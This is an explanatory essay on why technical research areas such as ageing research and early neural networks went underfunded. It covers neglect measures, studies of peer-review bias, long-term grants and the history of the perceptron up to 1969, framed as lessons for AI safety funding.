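# How neglected technical research areas got funded or stayed underfunded, and what this suggests for AI safety

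## What makes a research area neglected?

A neglected research area is one that gets less money or fewer researchers than its importance and the likely benefit of more work would justify. Governments, companies, foundations and individual donors pay for most research, and none of them can fund every proposal. Most unfunded proposals are soon forgotten, but in a few cases the researchers carried on with very little funding, or a single donor stepped in, and the work later turned out to matter a great deal. AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, grew up largely outside the usual channels of science funding. Its supporters often describe it as neglected, though whether it is depends partly on how the word is defined.

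Governments have had to choose between scientific fields since public science budgets became large. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, Weinberg (1964), who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, expected the demands of science to outgrow what society could allocate, so that someone would have to choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography. In the fuller text of the essay, published in the anthology *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, he put US government spending on research and development at $1.6 billion in 1950 and $14 billion in 1962. He warned that if scientists did not make the choices, congressional committees and budget officials would.

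### When a small budget is the right one

Some fields get little money because nobody yet knows how to make progress in them. In *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, Bromley (2003) restates Weinberg's two tests of a field's internal condition: whether it is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are really competent. Three more tests concern the technology the field might make possible, its help to neighbouring sciences and its value to society. A field can score very high on value to society without being ready for exploitation.

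Research on the causes of ageing may be neglected partly for good reason. According to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, ageing accounts in some way for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, yet only a tiny number of institutes study its causes rather than treating cancer, stroke and its other consequences. Many scientists think the problem is very hard, which explains part of the shortage and, if they are right, partly justifies it. 80,000 Hours therefore counts low spending in an area's favour only where other funders stay away for bad reasons.

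The caveat matters because funders do not hand out money at random. If they were all well informed and wanted the same things, they would move money to wherever the next dollar did the most good until no further move helped. The fields left with no money would then be the poor prospects, and a newcomer who looked for empty fields would do worse than one who chose at random. Real funders are less well informed and want different things, but anyone who calls an area neglected should still explain why others have not funded it. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments and other donors each have a reason not to act, and whether the work lies in a new field or between two disciplines, where academics tend to overlook it.

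It is hard to judge whether a field is ready for more money, and scientists can be half right about it. The US National Cancer Act of 1971 greatly increased research funding with the stated aim of conquering cancer, and many leading scientists opposed it. Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* quotes Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, who compared the plan to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The critics were right that no general cure was near, but much of the money went to basic biology. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, Craig Thompson, then head of that New York cancer centre, credits the Act with the tools of cell and molecular biology on which later treatments depended. He may be biased, since a member of the centre's board chaired the panel that framed the Act. Still, the episode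 suggests that a field that can't yet turn money into cures may be able to use it well for basic research, so a small budget is right only when more money would achieve little in both.

### Three measures of neglect

The simplest measure of neglect is spending relative to the size of the problem. Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and gets about 100 times as much research money, according to *Strategic Cause Selection*, a page by Coefficient Giving, the large US grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024) describes how the organisation uses such ratios to find opportunities that others may have missed. She adds that the ratios don't measure tractability, meaning whether more money would lead to progress.

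The ratio also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of the larger problem. It is also unclear which spending to count. Oehlsen estimates that $10–15 million a year goes to reducing lead exposure, but this leaves out private investment and basic research on how lead causes harm, and she concedes that "relevant" spending is hard to define precisely. For ageing, such omissions could change the assessment substantially, because 80,000 Hours thinks most progress there probably comes from biomedical research with other aims.

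For a hazardous technology, people often quote a different figure, the share of the total budget that goes to safety or prevention. Some governments fix this share in advance through a set-aside, a part of a technology programme's budget reserved for studying the technology's risks or social effects. But the share depends on the size of the whole budget, so it can change when the safety work doesn't. Suppose a reactor programme spends $1 billion a year, including $50 million (5 per cent) on safety research. If the programme grows to $4 billion and its safety research to $100 million, the share falls to 2.5 per cent even though safety research has doubled. If the government instead cuts the programme to $500 million but leaves safety research at $50 million, the share rises to 10 per cent with no increase in safety research.

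A fall in safety research's share of funding is more worrying when the hazard grows with the programme. It is probably a concern for reactors, because more designs raise more safety questions. It is less of a concern when testing whether a single material is toxic, which costs about the same however much of it industry makes. Managers can also inflate the share by relabelling, which means presenting existing work under a newly funded name without changing the work. For example, they can count ordinary reliability testing as safety research.

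A funder with new money to place needs to know the expected return on the next dollar, which economists call the marginal return. In Oehlsen's account, the ideal is to move money from areas where an extra dollar does less good to areas where it does more, until the returns are equal. Direct estimates are often out of reach, so analysts break the quantity into parts. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces this method to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at the project that became Open Philanthropy. It credits the formal version to Owen Cotton-Barratt, in late 2014. That version multiplies three terms:

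good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

When the three terms are multiplied, the intermediate units cancel. The last term depends only on the current budget. An extra $1 million raises a $10 million budget by 10 per cent and a $100 million budget by 1 per cent. A small budget therefore counts in an area's favour, but a low value in either of the other two terms can outweigh it.

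Cotton-Barratt argues that returns fall as a field grows, following what he calls a law of logarithmic returns. In a field with many unlike problems, the benefit B depends on the resources R roughly as B = k log R + c, where k and c are constants. Each doubling of the budget then adds roughly the same benefit, and the marginal return is proportional to k/R. He reasons that researchers take the cheap, fruitful problems first. As evidence, he notes that the cumulative number of US drug approvals has grown roughly linearly while spending on drug research grew exponentially. Under this rule, if spending on medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy each decade, every 3 per cent increase in the total adds about 0.6 of a month.

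The logarithmic rule is least reliable for very young fields, and many fields that may be neglected are young. Cotton-Barratt says that early returns may be higher than the rule implies, and cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors rose with the square root of the total number of contributors in new fields and with its logarithm in mature ones. Early returns can also be lower, since a field that needs a $50 million instrument may gain nothing from $10 million. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticises effective altruist research for relying on the assumption of diminishing returns at all.

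Tractability, the middle term of the formula, is mostly a matter of judgement. 80,000 Hours says it is typically the hardest of the three to score, and Oehlsen finds that many causes fall into a vague middle range where she cannot tell them apart. Coefficient Giving published an estimate of the social return on extra research and development in general, but said it was unsure how much weight the figure deserved. It also now relies somewhat less on tractability because it has seen areas that looked hopeless in their second year look feasible by their fifth.

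### An invented example

Suppose two crop diseases, greyleaf and blackstem, will each destroy $10 billion of harvests unless researchers find a remedy. Greyleaf research has a budget of $10 million, while blackstem research has $100 million.

| | Greyleaf | Blackstem |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Research budget | $10 million | $100 million |
| Research money per $1,000 of loss | $1 | $10 |
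| Loss averted by doubling the budget | 0.1%, or $10 million | 3%, or $300 million |
| Average return per extra dollar | $1 | $3 |

An extra dollar does three times as much good in blackstem research as in greyleaf research, even though blackstem has the larger budget and greyleaf looks ten times as neglected relative to the size of the problem. Nobody can grow the greyleaf fungus in a laboratory, so a second $10 million would mostly pay for more failed attempts, while blackstem researchers have a list of promising resistant strains and too few plots to test them on. The table gives the average return over a doubling of each budget. Under the logarithmic rule, the very next dollar returns about 1.44 times that average in both fields, so the ratio stays the same. An extra dollar would do as much good in greyleaf as in blackstem if doubling greyleaf's budget averted 0.3 per cent of the loss.

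Now suppose a graduate student finds a way to grow the fungus, and experts then expect that doubling the greyleaf budget would avert 5 per cent of the loss. The extra $10 million would save $500 million, or $50 for each extra dollar spent. Keeping the budget at $10 million, which was defensible before the discovery, would now be a bad mistake. Funders who formed their view of greyleaf before the discovery might take years to notice.

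### Who pays, and what they are rewarded for

The mainstream funders, which pay for most research in a discipline, are usually public agencies, defence agencies or large companies. Most public science agencies have other researchers score proposals through peer review. Agency officials answer to a legislature and do well when they can defend each grant as sound, while reviewers owe their standing to the discipline as it is. Weinberg wrote that a panel of specialists can tell whether a team will do the work competently, but has much more trouble judging whether the work deserves money ahead of something in another field, because "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same." He wanted panels to include people from neighbouring fields. When Bromley was science adviser to President George H. W. Bush, he saw the same bias in the surveys of physics that reached him. Enthusiasts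 had written them, and everything in them sounded worthy of more money. An area too new to have its own panel or survey has no one in these roles to argue for it.

Defence agencies often let one person decide what to fund. A programme manager at DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, can back a project that would divide a review panel, and succeeds if the work leads to something the armed forces can use. This allows risky research to be funded, but mainly in areas of military interest. In an essay included in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, Alan Waterman, the first director of the US National Science Foundation, worried about how such sponsors steer science. He observed that scientists on project grants have a reason to study what the sponsoring agency considers important, and recalled a remark by Vannevar Bush, the wartime organiser of American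 research, that applied research drives out basic research.

Companies profit from research they can sell, patent or keep secret, so they spend too little on public goods, whose benefits the buyer cannot keep from everyone else. If a firm proves that an old, unpatentable drug works against a new disease, its competitors can profit from the finding without paying for the research.

Foundations have neither customers nor voters to satisfy. Oehlsen cites a count of 157,064 foundations in 23 countries that together give more than $150 billion a year, and says many follow their founders' commitments to particular issues, places or institutions. Their staff are rewarded for serving those commitments, whether or not additional money could achieve more elsewhere. Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropy is better suited than business or government to work for people with little money or influence,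 and to work with great promise but a low chance of success. Few foundations are set up to fund such work, although they are free to do so.

Individual donors are freer still. They tend to choose causes that are familiar or have moved them, for example because of an inspiring teacher or a relative's illness, and their reward is largely personal. A rich donor can decide in an afternoon on a grant that an agency would take a year to review, but can also lose interest as quickly.

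### Four histories under one word

Some research areas have never had funding. Confirming this is hard, and 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Because these areas have no past results to examine, anyone making the case for one has to rely on argument and small trials.

Other areas had funding and lost it. This happened to American science in general in the 1960s, though from a high level of funding. Bromley recalls that federal spending on science and technology was rising by roughly 20 per cent a year in the middle of the decade, and that survey committees in physics and astronomy expected similar growth to continue, but it ended abruptly. A field that has lost funding still has papers, equipment and trained people, which a new funder can use to judge it. It may also have a reputation for failure, deserved or not.

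Research in an area is sometimes done under another name, as happens with ageing research in other parts of biomedicine. The budget under the area's own name then understates the total effort, and a new funder may pay for work that others have already tried.

Some areas get money only after a crisis. American science budgets grew in response to the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, a response Bromley called "somewhat hysterical". Budgets from after such an event may show no neglect, because the shortfall was in the earlier years. Measuring that shortfall means estimating a counterfactual effect, the difference that money made or would have made.

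The cases that follow come from existing histories and were chosen to cover different kinds of funder and different outcomes. Muehlhauser (2017), writing for Open Philanthropy, similarly gathered studies of early field growth from the organization's earlier work and from published collections. The cases here are not a random sample, and they may have survivorship bias because historians write more about ideas that later succeeded.

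## Why do funders pass over work that later matters?

Lists of rejected ideas that later won prizes can't show how often funders make mistakes, because of survivorship bias. Economists have instead worked out which research a profit-seeking company would pay for and, more recently, measured how public funders treat large numbers of proposals and scientists.

### Research that companies cannot sell

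Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, explained in 1959 why companies spend too little on public goods such as basic research. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a study that would produce $50 million in benefits, but it would get only $6 million of them and the rest would go to competitors and customers. The company will turn the study down, although society would be $40 million better off.

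Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained more fully why this happens. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. A buyer who does pay can copy the information at little cost and compete with the seller. Patents only partly solve the problem. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Even if the discoverer could charge everyone who used the metal for that reason, the result might lead another inventor to test chemically related metals without paying for the information.

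Research is also risky, and companies have trouble passing the risk to anyone else, because insurance against failure would weaken the researchers' motive to succeed. A large corporation can spread its risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution. He also pointed out a conflict that patents cannot remove: society gets the most from information when it is free, since it costs very little to pass on, but a company that expects to give its results away has no reason to pay for them.

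Later reviews have mostly supported the conclusion that markets alone would put too little into research. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on US government support for computing research, reaches this conclusion after considering serious theoretical objections to public subsidy. Garber and Romer make a similar case for medicine in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, where they see direct subsidies and stronger property rights as the government's two basic tools. Some companies do pay for basic research, and AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises a 1990 article in which Nathan Rosenberg tried to explain why.

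The argument implies that private funding will fall short, most of all where results are hardest to own. It doesn't explain why a public agency, which has nothing to sell, would also refuse good work, because that depends on how agencies choose what to fund.

### What reviewers do with novel proposals

Reviewer bias is hard to test for because nobody knows the true quality of a proposal. A low score for an unusual idea could reflect prejudice or good judgement. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, got round part of the problem by taking over the first stage of a real grant competition at a US medical school. The competition asked for ideas about endocrine disease and drew 150 short, single-author proposals. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers and gave each 15 proposals at random, which produced 2,130 scores.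 About a third of the reviewers had published on the disease, another third hadn't but had co-written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to it. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

Each reviewer scored a proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. The team measured how close a reviewer's work was to a proposal by comparing the standard subject keywords of the reviewer's own papers with those a professional librarian had assigned to the proposal. Because proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, any consistent difference between the scores of close and distant reviewers must come from that distance.

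Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers were harsher on work close to their own. In the most tightly controlled estimate, the most distant reviewers scored proposals about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones did. This gap is large because scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points after adjusting for generous reviewers and popular proposals. Ranking the proposals by only the closest experts' scores moved the average proposal about 32 places out of 150. The team thinks experts notice more faults. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, since the effect was no stronger for especially close work and did not differ between senior and junior reviewers.

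This result seems to contradict Weinberg's worry that specialists would be too kind to their own field, but the reviewers were judging single anonymous proposals and had no say over how much money endocrinology should get. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, committees know who the applicants are and discuss their proposals openly. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Danielle Li, who found that these committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members' work. The experts may have been harsher about details while still favoring their subject.

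The experiment also suggests, on weaker evidence, that reviewers like some novelty but mark down the most novel proposals. The team counted a proposal as novel if it combined keywords that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They could not assign novelty at random, so they compared novel and conventional proposals while adjusting for topic, length, references and the author's publication record. They had the necessary data for 689 of the 2,130 scores. Scores rose with novelty at first and fell only for the most novel fifth or so, so the team's straight-line estimate, which puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one, describes the pattern poorly.

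Boudreau and colleagues suspect that experts misread very novel ideas because they judge them by what they already know. If so, hiding applicants' names or averaging more opinions wouldn't help, since most reviewers would make the same mistake. Boudreau and colleagues concede that very novel proposals might be worse on average, but they found it odd that reviewers disagreed no more about these proposals than about others. If novel work has a small chance of great success, some reviewers should have seen that chance and given very high scores.

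### Good scores do predict good results

The best evidence for peer review comes from a much larger set of grants. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) of more than 100,000 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile score that ranks it against others the same committee has reviewed. Li and Agha compared grants from the same committee and year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, grants, degrees and institution. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents that drew on the work.

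The reviewers were therefore doing more than rewarding famous names. Their scores were even better at predicting outstanding papers. The same ten-point worse score was associated with 22 per cent fewer papers in the most cited 0.1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that reviewers favour only safe, minor work.

Review scores predict a grant's later productivity, but only weakly. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalyses Li and Agha's data, covering only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20 per cent, where most funding decisions are hard. It concludes that ranking good applications does little better than ordering them at random. Each one-point improvement in percentile score went with about 10 more citations on average, but the score explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity between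 grants. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a ten-point advantage of about 100 citations matters across thousands of grants but is barely noticeable in any one of them.

Li and Agha's result is also compatible with a bias against novelty. They studied only funded grants because a grant itself helps a scientist publish, so a comparison with rejected applicants would have mixed up the reviewers' foresight with the effect of the money. Their data therefore contain very little about the proposals that reviewers disliked most.

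As an extreme, invented example, suppose an agency receives 100 proposals, ten at each level of quality from 1 to 10, and one of the ten at each level is highly novel. Reviewers judge quality perfectly, except that they take two points off anything novel. The agency funds every proposal that scores 9 or 10. It therefore funds 18 conventional proposals and no novel ones, though two of the novel proposals were as good as those it funded. If someone later checks the 18 grants, their scores will match their results exactly, so peer review will look flawless even though it rejected every novel proposal.

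Real reviewing is much noisier than this, and some novel work does get through. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects the most promising applications, because better scores were associated with more influential work throughout the range they could observe. That inference is reasonable for ordinary biomedical research but weaker for a field with few established journals and researchers, whose proposals may rarely have been among the funded grants. Citations and patents are also imperfect measures of influence in such a field, because there are few other researchers to cite the work.

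### Longer grants that tolerate failure

Reviewers influence what scientists propose as well as what gets funded. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) reports that NIH panels often ask for extensive preliminary evidence, and that many applicants therefore submit work that is already well advanced. This can leave a new area stuck, because its researchers need funding to get the results that would persuade a panel to fund them.

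The paper opens with Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah, who asked NIH in 1980 to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to target particular genes in mammalian cells. NIH awarded the grant, and Capecchi put most of his effort into the third project anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed.

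Azoulay and colleagues studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US nonprofit, to see whether more lenient funding would lead more scientists to take such risks. The institute chooses scientists instead of projects, usually supports them for at least two five-year terms and lets them change direction. If it drops someone, it keeps paying for two more years. Its first review is lenient in practice as well as in policy. About 15 per cent of investigators lost their posts at the end of the first term, compared with 28 per cent of those who reached the end of the second. A scientist's recent achievements clearly affected the decision only at the second review.

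A fair comparison is difficult because the institute picks people who are already doing very well. The authors had no list of the candidates who narrowly missed out, so they built a comparison group from 393 winners of five prestigious prizes for young life scientists. These winners worked in the same subfields, and similar juries had chosen them. But the prizes were one-time awards worth about a third of a typical NIH grant, so the winners still had to apply to NIH.

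The study then estimated how likely each scientist was to receive a Howard Hughes appointment, based on their highly cited papers, NIH funding, career stage, sex and type of laboratory. Dropping scientists who had no comparable scientist in the other group left 69 of the 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995, and 348 prize winners. The preferred analysis gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

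Howard Hughes investigators published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison with prize winners implied they otherwise would have. The gap was 55 per cent for papers in the most cited 5 per cent of their year and about 97 per cent for those in the top 1 per cent. The investigators also moved into newer topics. The two groups' results stayed close for about three years and began to diverge after four or five, so a funder that judged these scientists after a three-year grant would have seen no benefit. When the investigators applied to NIH, its reviewers gave them worse scores than they gave the prize winners.

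The paper also reports that the investigators published 35 per cent more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had written before the appointment. It presents this as a sign of riskier research, but total output rose by a similar proportion, and more papers will normally include more weak ones, so the increase may only reflect higher output. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods. Still, the shift towards new topics seems better evidence that the scientists were exploring.

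Two other doubts matter more. Howard Hughes also gave its investigators a lot of money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of patience from that of a bigger budget. The selection jury may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do something original, and adjusting for past papers would not correct for that. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and expresses doubt that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. The results give some reason to think that long, flexible grants help excellent scientists try new things. They are little help in finding good people in a field with no prizes or senior figures to sit on a jury.

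### Fields with a dominant scientist

Some work never reaches a funder because the people who might have done it stay out of the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died early. Early deaths are useful to study because they usually have little to do with whether the field was already running out of ideas.

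After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the area, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. In the working-paper version, which covers 452 stars, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 per cent. Many of these non-collaborators were new to the area. They drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

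Funding decisions are only part of the explanation. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers kept outsiders away, and that newcomers entered only subfields where they could expect some support for unfamiliar ideas. The barriers might include hostile grant reviews. But outsiders also seemed reluctant to challenge a field's leading scientist while that person was alive, and agencies can't fund proposals they never receive. An agency's records in such a field could show a high success rate even though good lines of research were going unexplored.

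The study behind *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary for general readers, shows that the people already working in a field may be poor judges of how much could be done there. This matters to funders that rely on their advice. The summary also suggests that top scientists may stay in their fields too long. That may be too strong, because leaders also train people, set standards and attract money, and the fall in their collaborators' output after they die is a real loss.

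### Other ways to choose

If panels undervalue unusual work, an agency could let its staff overrule them. NIH staff occasionally do this. About 1 per cent of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores in the worse half of the ranking, so officials had almost certainly made an exception for them. Among these grants, the ones with worse scores later got more citations, which suggests that the officials had often seen something the panel missed. But they made few exceptions and presumably had strong reasons for each. They might do less well if they chose a quarter of all grants this way.

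Officials who have this freedom may still be afraid to use it. The Good Science Project, which argues for changes in how the US government funds research, says that agency staff suffer for funding projects that look foolish but never for turning down good ones. Between 1975 and 1988, Senator William Proxmire gave 168 "Golden Fleece Awards" to publicly funded projects he thought ridiculous, including one that compared the effects of tequila and gin on the aggressiveness of sunfish. Outside pressure can also help a field, as when patients lobby for research on their disease, but a field without such supporters faces only the risk of ridicule.

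Programme managers at defence agencies are partly protected from this. According to the Good Science Project, the US Office of Naval Research funded the physicist Leon Cooper's work on neural networks after NIH and the National Science Foundation refused. One success does not show that programme managers choose better on average. Testing that would require comparing all the projects they backed with similar ones that went through a panel.

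Another option is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the agency draws lots among the rest, sometimes after funding a few clear favourites. This makes most sense where scores predict little about results. In Li and Agha's data, applications near the top of the ranking produced noticeably more of the most cited papers than those ten percentile points lower, but between the 20th and 30th percentiles a ten-point difference hardly mattered. A lottery in that middle range would lose very few outstanding papers and spare reviewers from arguing over tiny differences, while one that included the best applications would lose more of those papers.

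A lottery helps novel proposals only if they get into the draw. Suppose the agency in the invented example draws its 18 grants at random from every proposal that scores 7 or more. The draw contains 38 proposals, including the two good novel ones, and each has a 47 per cent chance of being funded. But the average quality of the funded work falls from 9.5 to about 8.6, because many excellent conventional proposals lose their places to good ones. This drop would be smaller with real reviewers, whose scores are less accurate. Even so, an agency that wants to fund more novel work would probably do better to correct the bias directly than to add chance to the whole process.

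Boudreau and colleagues suggest that an agency could counter bias against novel proposals by warning reviewers about it, showing them a statistic on how unusual each proposal is, or adjusting the scores of reviewers who are habitually harsh or work very close to the topic. These remedies are cheap, but they depend on knowing how large the bias is. If very novel proposals are somewhat worse on average, an agency that raises their scores to match the others will fund too many of them.

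### Why a rejection proves so little

These studies make it likely that funders undervalue very unusual research on average, though the size of the error is uncertain. The studies cannot show which rejected ideas deserved funding. In the invented example, reviewers scored all ten novel proposals two points too low, and the agency rejected them all. It was right to reject eight of them, which would have fallen short even with the two points restored. An applicant who knew the panel was biased could conclude only that her proposal deserved a higher score, which might still have been too low for funding.

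The Good Science Project has collected more than a dozen stories of scientists who struggled to get grants for important work, including Katalin Karikó, whose early research on messenger RNA contributed to Covid vaccines. When Leroy Hood proposed an automated DNA sequencer in the early 1980s, reviewers told him that it was impossible, or that graduate students could do the job more easily. These stories show that review panels can be badly wrong. But NIH and the National Science Foundation together review more than 89,000 applications a year, and NIH funds fewer than one in six, so even an excellent system would reject some work that later proved important. The Good Science Project acknowledges that its examples might be unrepresentative, and proposes that independent researchers compare such missed opportunities with similar applications from the same period.

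Capecchi's success does not prove that the reviewers of 1980 misjudged his chances, because a project with a 5 per cent chance of working will sometimes work. They may still have been wrong to advise against his project, if the potential benefit was large enough to justify the risk. To judge their advice, one would need to know what happened to many projects that looked equally unlikely at the time.

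Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists abandoned between a third and a half of their rejected projects, along with the line of work each belonged to. Some of those ideas were surely bad and others may have been very good, but nobody can know which are which because the experiments were never done.

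## How did neural network research survive without much support?

Scientists eventually did the neural network research that funders had turned down, so this is one of the few cases where we can see what the funders missed. A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass signals to each other through connections of adjustable strength. Researchers train it by showing it examples and adjusting the connections when it gives wrong answers, rather than programming it step by step. Most leading AI systems now work this way, but for long stretches between the mid-1960s and 2012, most computer scientists doubted the approach was promising.

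Three claims in the popular story are exaggerated: that a single book killed neural network research in 1969, that AI as a whole then went through a funding "winter", and that a small Canadian programme rescued neural networks decades later.

### The Navy's perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, announced a machine called the perceptron to the press in Washington. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based partly on interviews with people involved, describes the demonstration. Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron on an IBM computer and showed it 100 squares, each on the left or right of a field. It got the side right 97 times. But it treated two images as similar only if they covered much the same part of the field, so it could not have told squares from triangles if both had appeared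 on either side at random.

Newspapers promised much more. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Rosenblatt complained about the coverage and listed the perceptron's limits in his own papers, but many researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought he wanted publicity. One of them, Marvin Minsky, had gone to high school with him and argued with him at conferences.

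Minsky belonged to a rival school, symbolic AI, whose programs manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Symbolic AI had far more money than neural network research. The defence agency DARPA, then known as ARPA, supplied about 75 per cent of US funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, and concentrated it on a few centres of symbolic research. Marvin Denicoff, then an official at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. The symbolic laboratories also had much better access to digital computers. A neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute did not get a digital computer for its simulations until 1964.

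The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA backed well-connected groups without formal competitive review. This worked very well in other parts of computing, including the research that led to the internet, but in AI it made most American funding depend on which approach one agency preferred.

### What a single layer cannot compute

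A perceptron's output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold. Training changes the weights. Rosenblatt argued, correctly, that if some set of weights gives the right answers, training will find one. But no such weights exist for some very simple tasks.

Suppose the unit has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". Let the weights be a and b, and the threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t cannot be negative. When only x is 1, the unit must switch on, so a is greater than t, and likewise b is greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights and threshold can therefore produce exclusive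 or.

An extra layer solves the problem. Unit A switches on when at least one input is 1, and unit B switches on when both are. The output unit subtracts B from A and switches on if the result is above 0.5.

| x | y | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved more general results of this kind. They studied parity (deciding whether an odd or even number of inputs are on) and connectedness (deciding whether a figure is all in one piece). Rosenblatt's machine had a layer of fixed units in front of the adjustable one. Minsky and Papert showed that the machine could compute parity only if at least one fixed unit took in the entire image, which defeats the purpose of building a complex judgement out of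 many simple ones.

These proofs applied to networks with one adjustable layer. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could do more, but not how to train them. Training them requires a rule for deciding which inner connections to change when the network gives a wrong answer. Rosenblatt and two other groups tried to find one in the 1960s and failed. Minsky and Papert wrote that, in their intuitive judgement, adding layers would prove sterile, but they also called checking that judgement an important research problem. A funder who accepted both statements would have kept funding some work on networks with more layers.

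### The money had already gone

Most of the field had collapsed before the book appeared. The Stanford Research Institute group ran out of money for its machine, Minos, in 1966 and moved to a robotics project within symbolic AI. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had begun to use its methods for antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt carried on, but Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. Minsky's arguments had been circulating for about a decade by then, so they may have done much of their damage before he and Papert published them.

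Minsky and Papert did want to influence funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines even though their work seemed to be going nowhere. He said this was when he and Papert set out to establish what the machines could do. Papert later admitted that some hostility lay behind the project. But Papert (1988) objected that the standard history cast him in a "romantic story" that resembled a fairy tale.

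The funders had reasons for limiting their support. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for Rosenblatt's Navy grant, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time, and was not sure what Rosenblatt would have done with more money. Test results gave some support to this view. After 75 rounds of training on 75 images of map symbols, Minos still got about five of those same images wrong. Denicoff's theory was that any programme makes 80 or 90 per cent of its progress within a few years, after which researchers keep asking for one more year and one more million dollars. That may be true of most programmes, but it was badly wrong for neural networks.

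Politics also worked against Rosenblatt. He had been involved in the peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 then required military-funded research to have direct military relevance. After Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, a senior colleague at Cornell University said that Rosenblatt had once had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants and had lost nearly all of that money because of the amendment. This is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's much smaller figures. The colleague may have been counting other projects, since Rosenblatt also studied memory in rats.

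Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, concludes that the technical arguments could not have settled the dispute between neural networks and symbolic AI, and that symbolic AI won because it had the money, the computers and the institutions. His evidence that neural network research was in crisis before 1969 is strong. But he follows a school of sociology which holds, as a matter of method, that technical superiority never explains how a scientific controversy ends, so he was likely to give too little weight to how poorly the neural network machines worked.

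The Navy was probably right not to build a giant perceptron in the 1960s. Letting nearly all work on the training problem lapse is harder to defend, since a few small grants might have kept it going.

### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

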